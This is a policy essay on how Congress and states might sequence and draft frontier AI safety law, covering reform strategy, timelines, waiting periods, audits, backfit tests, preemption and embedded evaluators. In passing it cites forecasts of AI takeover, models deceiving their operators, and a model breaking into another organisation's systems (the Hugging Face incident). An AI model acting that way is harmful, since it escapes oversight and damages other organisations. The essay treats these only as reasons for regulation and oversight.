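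Most companies affected by an AI licensing law would be in the position of the 60 uncertain voters. Frontier developers know they would have to apply for licences, but the thousands of firms that build products on their models can't tell whether licensing would delay them or save them from a ruinous accident. In the example, the reform would pass by 60 to 40 if everyone knew who the losers were, so drafters can help by reducing this uncertainty and specifying who has to do what. California's legislators did something similar when they raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 to $500 million, which assured almost every company in the state that it would not face the heavier duties.

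The winners could also offer to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners gave up 0.7, each loser would receive 1.05 and everyone would be better off. But after the vote, the winners would have the majority needed to cancel the payments. This may be one reason AI companies want preemption of state laws in the same bill as their new federal duties rather than in a later one.

### A reversible first step

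Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, found that a gradual reform may be easier to start when nobody knows whether the reform will be good for the country as a whole. Suppose a licensing law is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12. Its average value is −1, so legislators reject it. Now suppose they can first take a small, easily reversed step that is worth −1 and reveals the law's value. Half the time, they learn that the law would be harmful and stop. The other half of the time, they go ahead and gain 10. The average is now 5 − 1 = +4, so they accept the plan.

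The step has to be fairly easy to undo. If reversing it meant a loss of more than 8, the plan would be worth less than nothing, because legislators would take that loss half the time. The step also has to be informative. If the trial gives the right answer with probability p and legislators go ahead only after a good result, the plan is worth 5p − 6(1 − p) − 1, or 11p − 7. This is positive only if p is above about 64 percent.

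A trial of AI licensing would probably reveal its drawbacks sooner than its benefits. Within a year, officials would know how long approvals took and how many startups had given up, but if no catastrophe occurred, they would still know little about whether licensing had prevented one. Legislators who judged the trial only by what they could measure might abandon a good rule.

Dewatripont and Roland also recommend ordering the steps so that each creates supporters for the next. For example, an early audit requirement would create supporters by giving auditing firms a business. Dewatripont and Roland add that companies may invest more under gradual reform because they gain less by waiting to see how it turns out.

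### The case for acting at once

Both sides of the debate over Eastern Europe wanted reforms that later governments could not undo. Roland writes in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that gradualists hoped to do this by building support at each stage. Advocates of a big bang wanted to use a short period of weak opposition, a policy window in Kingdon's terms, to take reforms so far that reversing them would be too difficult.

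Some reforms also work only in combination. Licensing, for example, needs standards that licence holders must meet. Similarly, few people will train to audit frontier models until a law requires audits, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are so few auditors. A law that sets a date for compulsory audits and pays for training in the meantime could solve both problems.

Gradual reform gives opponents time to regroup, and it can lose supporters even when it goes to plan. Suppose 100 voters know that 68 of them will gain 1 and 32 will lose 1, but not which ones. Each is more likely to gain than lose, so all 100 vote yes. The first stage then benefits 40 of them. Among the 60 still waiting, 28 will gain and 32 will lose, so each is now slightly more likely to lose than gain. They can stop the reform by 60 votes to 40.

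The evidence from the former communist countries is mixed. The Cato Institute, looking back after 25 years, found that early and rapid reformers had shorter recessions than gradual ones and did better on income and human development. But several of the fast reformers were close to Western Europe and could expect to join the European Union, which probably helped them however fast they reformed. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of the economic reform*, ran simulations based on data from these countries and found that even a small chance that reforms would be reversed favoured gradualism.

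### How many attempts are left

Reformers in other industries had time to fail and try again. American drug law took 56 years to go from requiring honest labels to requiring proof of safety and effectiveness, and Congress took 40 years to fix the chemicals law. Even the ozone treaty, the fastest of these cases, took three years to go from modest cuts to a full phase-out.

AI may leave much less time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human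 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Most of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues tried gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The group's forecasts have changed a great deal. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift of more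 than a year in three months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even under his version of the group's model, the speed-up that METR reported in November had less than a 4 percent chance of happening.

Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many people are sceptical. Surveys of experts have given later dates. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That survey is now three years old, and many respondents probably now expect this to happen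 sooner.

The table converts each of these forecasts into the number of Congresses left before its milestone, counting from January 2027. The forecasts are only roughly comparable because they are about different milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Years left | Congresses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher during 2027 | At most 1 | At most ½ |
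| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Even odds of the same before 2029 | 2 | 1 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | 3 | 1½ |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Even odds of AI outperforming humans at every task by 2047 | 20 | 10 |

Putting a law into practice takes some of that time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a frontier developer under it until August 2026. California is quicker, but a bill that its governor signs in the autumn of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after the period in which Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman researcher to arrive.

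When very capable AI arrives may matter less than how fast it then changes the world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about extinction also expect very capable AI soon, but think it will transform the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring this speed by how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would fit into one calendar year. At two years of progress per calendar year, legislators could still pass several laws after 2027 and learn from each, whereas at fifty, a century of ordinary progress would happen during a single two-year Congress.

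### What a six-week delay buys

Developers could give legislators more time by slowing down. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, applies to pretraining, when a new model learns from an enormous body of text before the company refines it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

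The AI Futures Project estimated that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the postponement would still be a small fraction of the delay. The company's other research continues during the delay, with help from the models it already has.

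Amodei's other proposal would slow progress more, by making developers wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's median estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers observe the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

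| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated similar delays for superintelligence, 37 days from the shorter wait and 126 from a 60-day one. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. A delay of 126 days is about a sixth of one Congress and well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

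Delays this short don't give legislators time for another round of reform. Anthropic's pause is useful mainly for the work the company does during it. Six weeks spent improving security could matter a great deal if it stopped someone from stealing the model, since a thief would not honor any waiting period. But outsiders have trouble judging how much the pause adds. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway.

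To gain whole two-year Congresses for reform, governments would have to restrict AI research itself at every leading company. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would leave six and a half Congresses, more than enough time for a reform like the ozone treaty but much less than drug law needed.

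### When steps are better

The number of Congresses left can change which strategy is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong regime has three equally important parts. Reformers can put all three into one bill with a 30 percent chance of passing in each Congress, or into three successive bills with a 60 percent chance each. They can attempt one bill per Congress, retrying any that fails in the next. The table gives the average share of full protection in force when time runs out.

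| Congresses available | One large bill | Three bills, each useful alone | Three bills, useful only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 86% | 68% |
| 10 | 97% | Over 99% | 99% |

With one or two Congresses left, the large bill is better even if each part is useful alone. With five left, three separate bills are slightly better, provided they don't depend on one another. With ten, reformers will probably succeed either way, but gradual reform also lets legislators correct their mistakes, an advantage the table leaves out.

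These percentages may be too high, given that the Senate could not pass even a modest bill in September 2026, but their ratio matters more than their exact values. If there is time for only one attempt, the large bill is the better choice when it is more than a third as likely to pass as the small one. A licensing law with a 5 percent chance would therefore be a worse choice than an audit law with a 60 percent chance.

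Some parts of a reform may also matter more than others. Gradualists usually start with incident reports and disclosure, but with only one Congress left, there may be no later laws for these to inform. Reformers who can pass only one part should therefore choose the one that does most to prevent irreversible harm, such as a power to stop a dangerous training run. A part that slowed AI research by several years would be even more valuable, because it would give legislators time to pass the others.

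Small steps are therefore the better strategy if the 2023 survey is roughly right, or if capable AI arrives in 2027 but changes the world slowly. They work best for rules that are useful on their own and whose mistakes show up within a few years. Reforming all at once is better if either the AI Futures Project's November forecast or Patel's is right, fast change follows, and a large bill has a realistic chance of passing.

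The short forecast can affect legislators' choice even if they think it is probably wrong. In the example with three useful parts, the large bill does better by 10 percentage points if there is one Congress left and worse by a little over 2 if there are ten. If those were the only two possibilities, the large bill would be the better choice if the chance of having only one Congress were above about 19 percent. That threshold would be higher if a hastily written large law could do serious damage, as it does half the time in the example of the licensing law worth +10 or −12.

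## Writing the transition: existing models, deadlines and powers to tighten

Any stronger AI law Congress passes will take effect while people are already using models that no regulator has assessed. Its drafters must decide what happens to those models, who can tighten the rules later, and whether states may go further. Such clauses get less attention than a law's main duties, but they caused many of the problems with the American laws on medical devices and chemicals.

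### Models already in use

Drafters can exempt existing models, give their developers extra time to comply, or have a regulator reassess them. In AI, an exemption seems to weaken new rules only briefly, because developers replace their models so often. If companies retire most models within two years, an exemption for those on sale in January 2027 would cover few models still in use in 2029.

But developers often build a new version by training an old one further, and the exemption may pass to the new version. Suppose a law treats a modified model as the same model unless the modification used more than 10 percent of the original training computation. A developer could then release five updates of 8 percent each, adding 40 percent in total, without any of them counting as a new model. The fifth version might help with attacks that the first could not, and nobody would have assessed either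 version. The 510(k) route for medical devices had a similar problem, because each device only had to resemble an earlier one.

Counting the modifications together would stop this trick. But it is safer to require every new version to meet the new standard, whatever model it is based on, because developers can also make a model more capable without further training, for example by connecting it to new tools.

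Current laws only partly solve the problem. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. The EU gave providers until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that has kept improving a model released in early 2025 could therefore argue that the 2027 deadline also covers the improved version.

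Reassessment is more practical for AI than it was for drugs. The FDA had thousands of products to review, while an AI regulator would face perhaps a few dozen frontier models and could start with the most capable. Developers would supply the evidence, and a model without adequate evidence by the deadline would lose its riskier functions or come off the market. These restrictions work poorly for a model whose weights are public, because the regulator could stop large cloud companies from hosting it but could not stop people from running their own copies.

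### The nuclear backfit rule

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has a formal test for backfits, which are changes it requires at plants it has already licensed because it has changed its rules or its interpretation of them. The commission can order a backfit without weighing the cost if the plant needs it to protect the public adequately or to comply with existing requirements. Otherwise, the commission has to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost.

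The rule took this form in 1988, after a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version that seemed to let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what protection was adequate.

The NRC applied both parts of the test after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. It ordered American plants to prepare equipment for cooling their reactors during a long loss of power, and it did not have to justify the cost because it considered this necessary for adequate protection. Its staff also recommended fitting the vents of about 30 older reactors with filters to trap radioactive material. The benefits they could calculate were smaller than the cost, though they thought other considerations made up the difference. The commissioners dropped the idea in 2015.

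An AI law could borrow the first half by listing dangers that developers must address regardless of cost, such as models giving expert help with biological weapons. The cost test would be harder to apply, because nuclear engineers have spent decades estimating how often each part of a reactor fails, but nobody has comparable estimates of how often a model will deceive its operators.

The short life of AI models would also distort the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $30 million to develop and prevents an average of $2 million of harm a month. For a model with one year of use left, the benefit is $24 million, so the safeguard fails the test. If the developer can reuse it at little expense on three later models, each in use for a year, the total benefit is $96 million and the safeguard passes. A regulator that judged each model separately would keep rejecting the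 safeguard, even though its total benefit exceeds its cost.

### Who can tighten the rules

California's legislators wrote SB 53's thresholds into the statute, so only they can change them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, argued that Congress should not copy this law for the whole country. It found four things missing:

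- **Verification.** Nobody checks systematically whether companies follow their frameworks. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.
- **Updating.** No agency can change which models the law covers or what a framework must contain.
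- **Emergency response.** A company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the law to reduce it.

The complaint about standards is slightly too strong, since the law lists subjects that every framework must address. The complaint about updating applies much more to Congress than to California. As ARI points out, California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and receives annual advice on SB 53's definitions, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members agree on the need. ARI therefore wanted to give a federal agency the power to change the thresholds, the required contents of frameworks and the list of incidents that companies must report.

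Congress would have to grant such a power explicitly. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that tried to stretch a vague AI law to cover a new danger might well lose in court.

An agency with the power to tighten rules may also fail to use it, as the FDA did for decades with high-risk devices. Congress found a remedy for such delays in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which required the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes by fixed dates. If the agency had no standard for a waste by the last date, in May 1990, nobody could bury that waste. Companies that needed landfills therefore had a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the final set on time.

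An AI law could use a milder version. Congress might give a regulator until January 2028 to publish audit standards. If the regulator missed that date, the safety chapter of the EU Code would bind American developers until it published them. Most of the large developers have already signed that chapter. Developers that preferred an American standard would have a reason to help the regulator meet its deadline.

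The power to tighten standards usually includes the power to loosen them, which matters when administrations change. Congress could let the regulator raise standards by itself but reserve for itself the power to lower them. This would resemble the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, which has mostly been used to tighten controls, but it would also keep a pointless standard in place until Congress acted. A reasonable compromise would be to let the regulator lower standards if it publishes its evidence 90 days beforehand.

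### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Preemption determines whether states can make up for a weak federal law. States may add stricter rules if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

Cigarette labelling shows how a weak federal ceiling can keep states from adopting stronger rules. In 1965 Congress required packets to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and barred states from requiring any other health warning on them. A few years later it also barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. Congress did not let states limit when, where and how companies advertise until 2009, and even then it did not let them restrict what the advertisements say.

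Bommasani and colleagues draw a different lesson from tobacco in the California Report. In a passage that ARI quotes, they write that cigarette companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, so governments need independent verification as well as transparency. Under a federal ceiling modelled on SB 53, companies would report on their own safety, and states could not require anyone to verify what they reported.

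The Senate draft of September 2026 would have barred states from setting stricter rules, but it would have been much stronger than California's law. According to Stan, a company could have gone to court to challenge an order blocking its model, whereas Anthropic's leaked bill would have required the government to go to court to get such an order. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the tests, and they published no text. States would therefore have given up their own laws for a federal regime of unknown strength.

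A ceiling can also have an end date, like the three-year suspension of state laws that Obernolte and Trahan proposed. In return, their June draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The end date makes the ceiling less dangerous only if AI changes little in those three years.

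By December the bargaining had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

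Amodei now favours a floor and thinks that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but would accept preemption on more ordinary subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content.

Companies can fairly complain about having to follow fifty different laws, although so far the states have largely copied one another. Congress could address this by overriding state rules on a subject only after a federal standard on that subject takes effect. Under that rule, states could require audits until a federal audit system was working, which would give the industry a reason to want one soon.

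### What developers can do before a law passes

Developers can try stronger practices without waiting for Congress. One practice already under way is embedded evaluation, in which an outsider works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Such tests also don't cover the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

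In October Anthropic gave a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

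Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whose authority comes from a statute. The arrangement is still useful as a trial, since METR will learn what access an evaluator needs and legislators can then write that into law.

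Trial audits could also measure how much auditors miss. Suppose two teams examine the same company separately. One finds ten problems, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40 percent. If the teams work independently and every problem is equally easy to find, the second team has probably found about 40 percent of all the problems, which puts the total at 8 / 0.4 = 20. The two teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because some problems are hard for anyone to find. A company could run this exercise now, and the figures would make an auditing law easier to write.

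Alongside its framework, a developer could write a safety case for each model, as British operators do for each oil platform. Regulators could study the early safety cases before making them compulsory. Even a weak one would be informative, because it would show which claims nobody can yet support.

SB 53 lets companies publish a change to their commitments up to 30 days after making it. A company could instead publish any weaker text 60 days in advance and apply the old text to every model already in training. Employees and outside experts would have time to object, and the company could not relax a rule at the last minute to release a finished model that violated it.

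### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic is already doing about them. The table matches each principle with the company's closest voluntary step, drawing on the essay and on accounts of it by Lifland and Parekh.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed |
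| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or by organisations it licenses, with a government power to block releases, internal use and training | Works with outside evaluators, none of whom can block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Gives this access to a METR team |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | Is trying a 14-day wait |
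| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment above certain capability levels until safety and security improve to match | Has delayed its next training run and paused general release of new frontier models |

The speed limit is meant to break the loop in which each new model immediately starts improving the next. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that even 14 days gives human researchers more time to study a model before it starts that work. Safety and security teams can use the model during the wait. Anthropic has also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, as CyberScoop reports, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can end them when it likes.

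Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's demand for "rigorous, mandatory testing". Parekh observes that such testing, combined with pacing, would be close to a licence to train. This would take the law to the top rung of the ladder and well beyond Anthropic's leaked bill, under which the government could act only against an imminent risk.

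Lifland supports the first three principles and thinks the waiting period is promising but too short. He disagrees about pacing and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap is easier to check, since an inspector can count chips more reliably than anyone can judge whether safeguards match a model's abilities. Until such judgements improve, a law could use a cap as the default and let a company exceed it if the company shows that its safeguards are adequate.

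On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They named no government role or means of enforcement, so their proposal would leave the present regime unchanged.

### How each position would choose

The table sets out how supporters of each position would probably settle these choices, judging by their general arguments.

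| Choice | Gradualists | Advocates of replacement | Those preparing for a crisis | Defenders of light rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Phase them in over a year or two | Reassess them all and suspend those without evidence of safety | Reassess them after a serious incident, under a procedure written in advance | Exempt them unless a cost test justifies the new duty |
| Power to tighten | An agency raises standards in stages | Strict standards from the first day, which an agency cannot relax | Emergency powers that lie unused until an incident | Only the legislature, and every rule expires unless renewed |
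| State laws | A floor, so that states can test stricter rules | A floor | Whichever version can win votes, agreed before the next alarm | A ceiling |
| Developers' own measures | Try them voluntarily, then require them | Keep the tests but take away the final decision | Use them as drafts for a future law | Leave them voluntary |

Some of these choices can be combined. For example, Congress could phase in existing models and also give a regulator emergency powers. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues for drafting such mechanisms now because policymakers will otherwise turn to a flawed version later. This argument should appeal to gradualists as much as to anyone waiting for a crisis.

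### From hired auditors to a power to block a release

A worked example can start from the White House Accord. The dates up to January 2027 are real, and the later ones are invented.

| Step | Legal basis | Who must agree | Trigger for the next step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026 to 31 January 2027:** six companies hire auditors and set internal standards | None; the Accord is voluntary | The companies | The auditors are in place | Auditors have contracts but no date for finishing |
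| **By 30 June 2027:** each auditor completes a trial audit and publishes a summary | Contracts between companies and auditors | The companies and their auditors | Congress passes an audit law by the end of 2027 | Every company passes, or separate teams find different problems |
| **1 July 2028:** audits become compulsory for new and existing frontier models | A federal statute | The House, the Senate (in practice 60 senators) and the president | 1 January 2029, or an earlier serious incident | Companies replace strict auditors with lenient ones |
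| **1 January 2029:** a regulator can block a release | The same statute | Nobody new; the regulator decides and a court can review | A review in 2030 of whether to cover training | The regulator never refuses or changes anything, or courts overturn its orders |

The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, so the first step could fail even if every company keeps its word. All six could announce an auditor on 31 December and have no completed audit a year later. The administration could prevent this by adding a completion date at its next meeting with the companies.

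The law should not wait for the trial audits to succeed. If it did, companies that dislike the law would have a reason to make the trials fail. Poor results would also be a reason to regulate auditors more closely. The trials should determine what the audit standard says, but the date it takes effect should stay fixed.

Putting compulsory audits and the blocking power into one statute avoids the need for a second bill, which a president satisfied with audits alone might veto. Because the blocking power takes effect six months after the audits begin, the regulator has time to compare audits before it has to refuse anyone. The delay is also a concession to critics who think the law is hasty, since Congress could repeal the blocking power before it took effect if the audits proved worthless.

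If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, though, January 2029 is far too late. The statute needs an early trigger that an outsider can recognise, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems. The break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified. Once the law was in force, such an incident would activate the blocking power immediately, and the regulator could also order the company to stop using the model internally until it had investigated.

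In case Congress passes nothing in 2027, California's legislators could amend SB 53 that year to require audits from July 2028 unless a federal audit law is in force by then. The amendment would need only a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature. New York's new office might be able to require some of the same checks under its existing rulemaking power. Neither state could then block releases, but the auditors would have legal backing, and Congress would have working audits to build on when it next took up the question.
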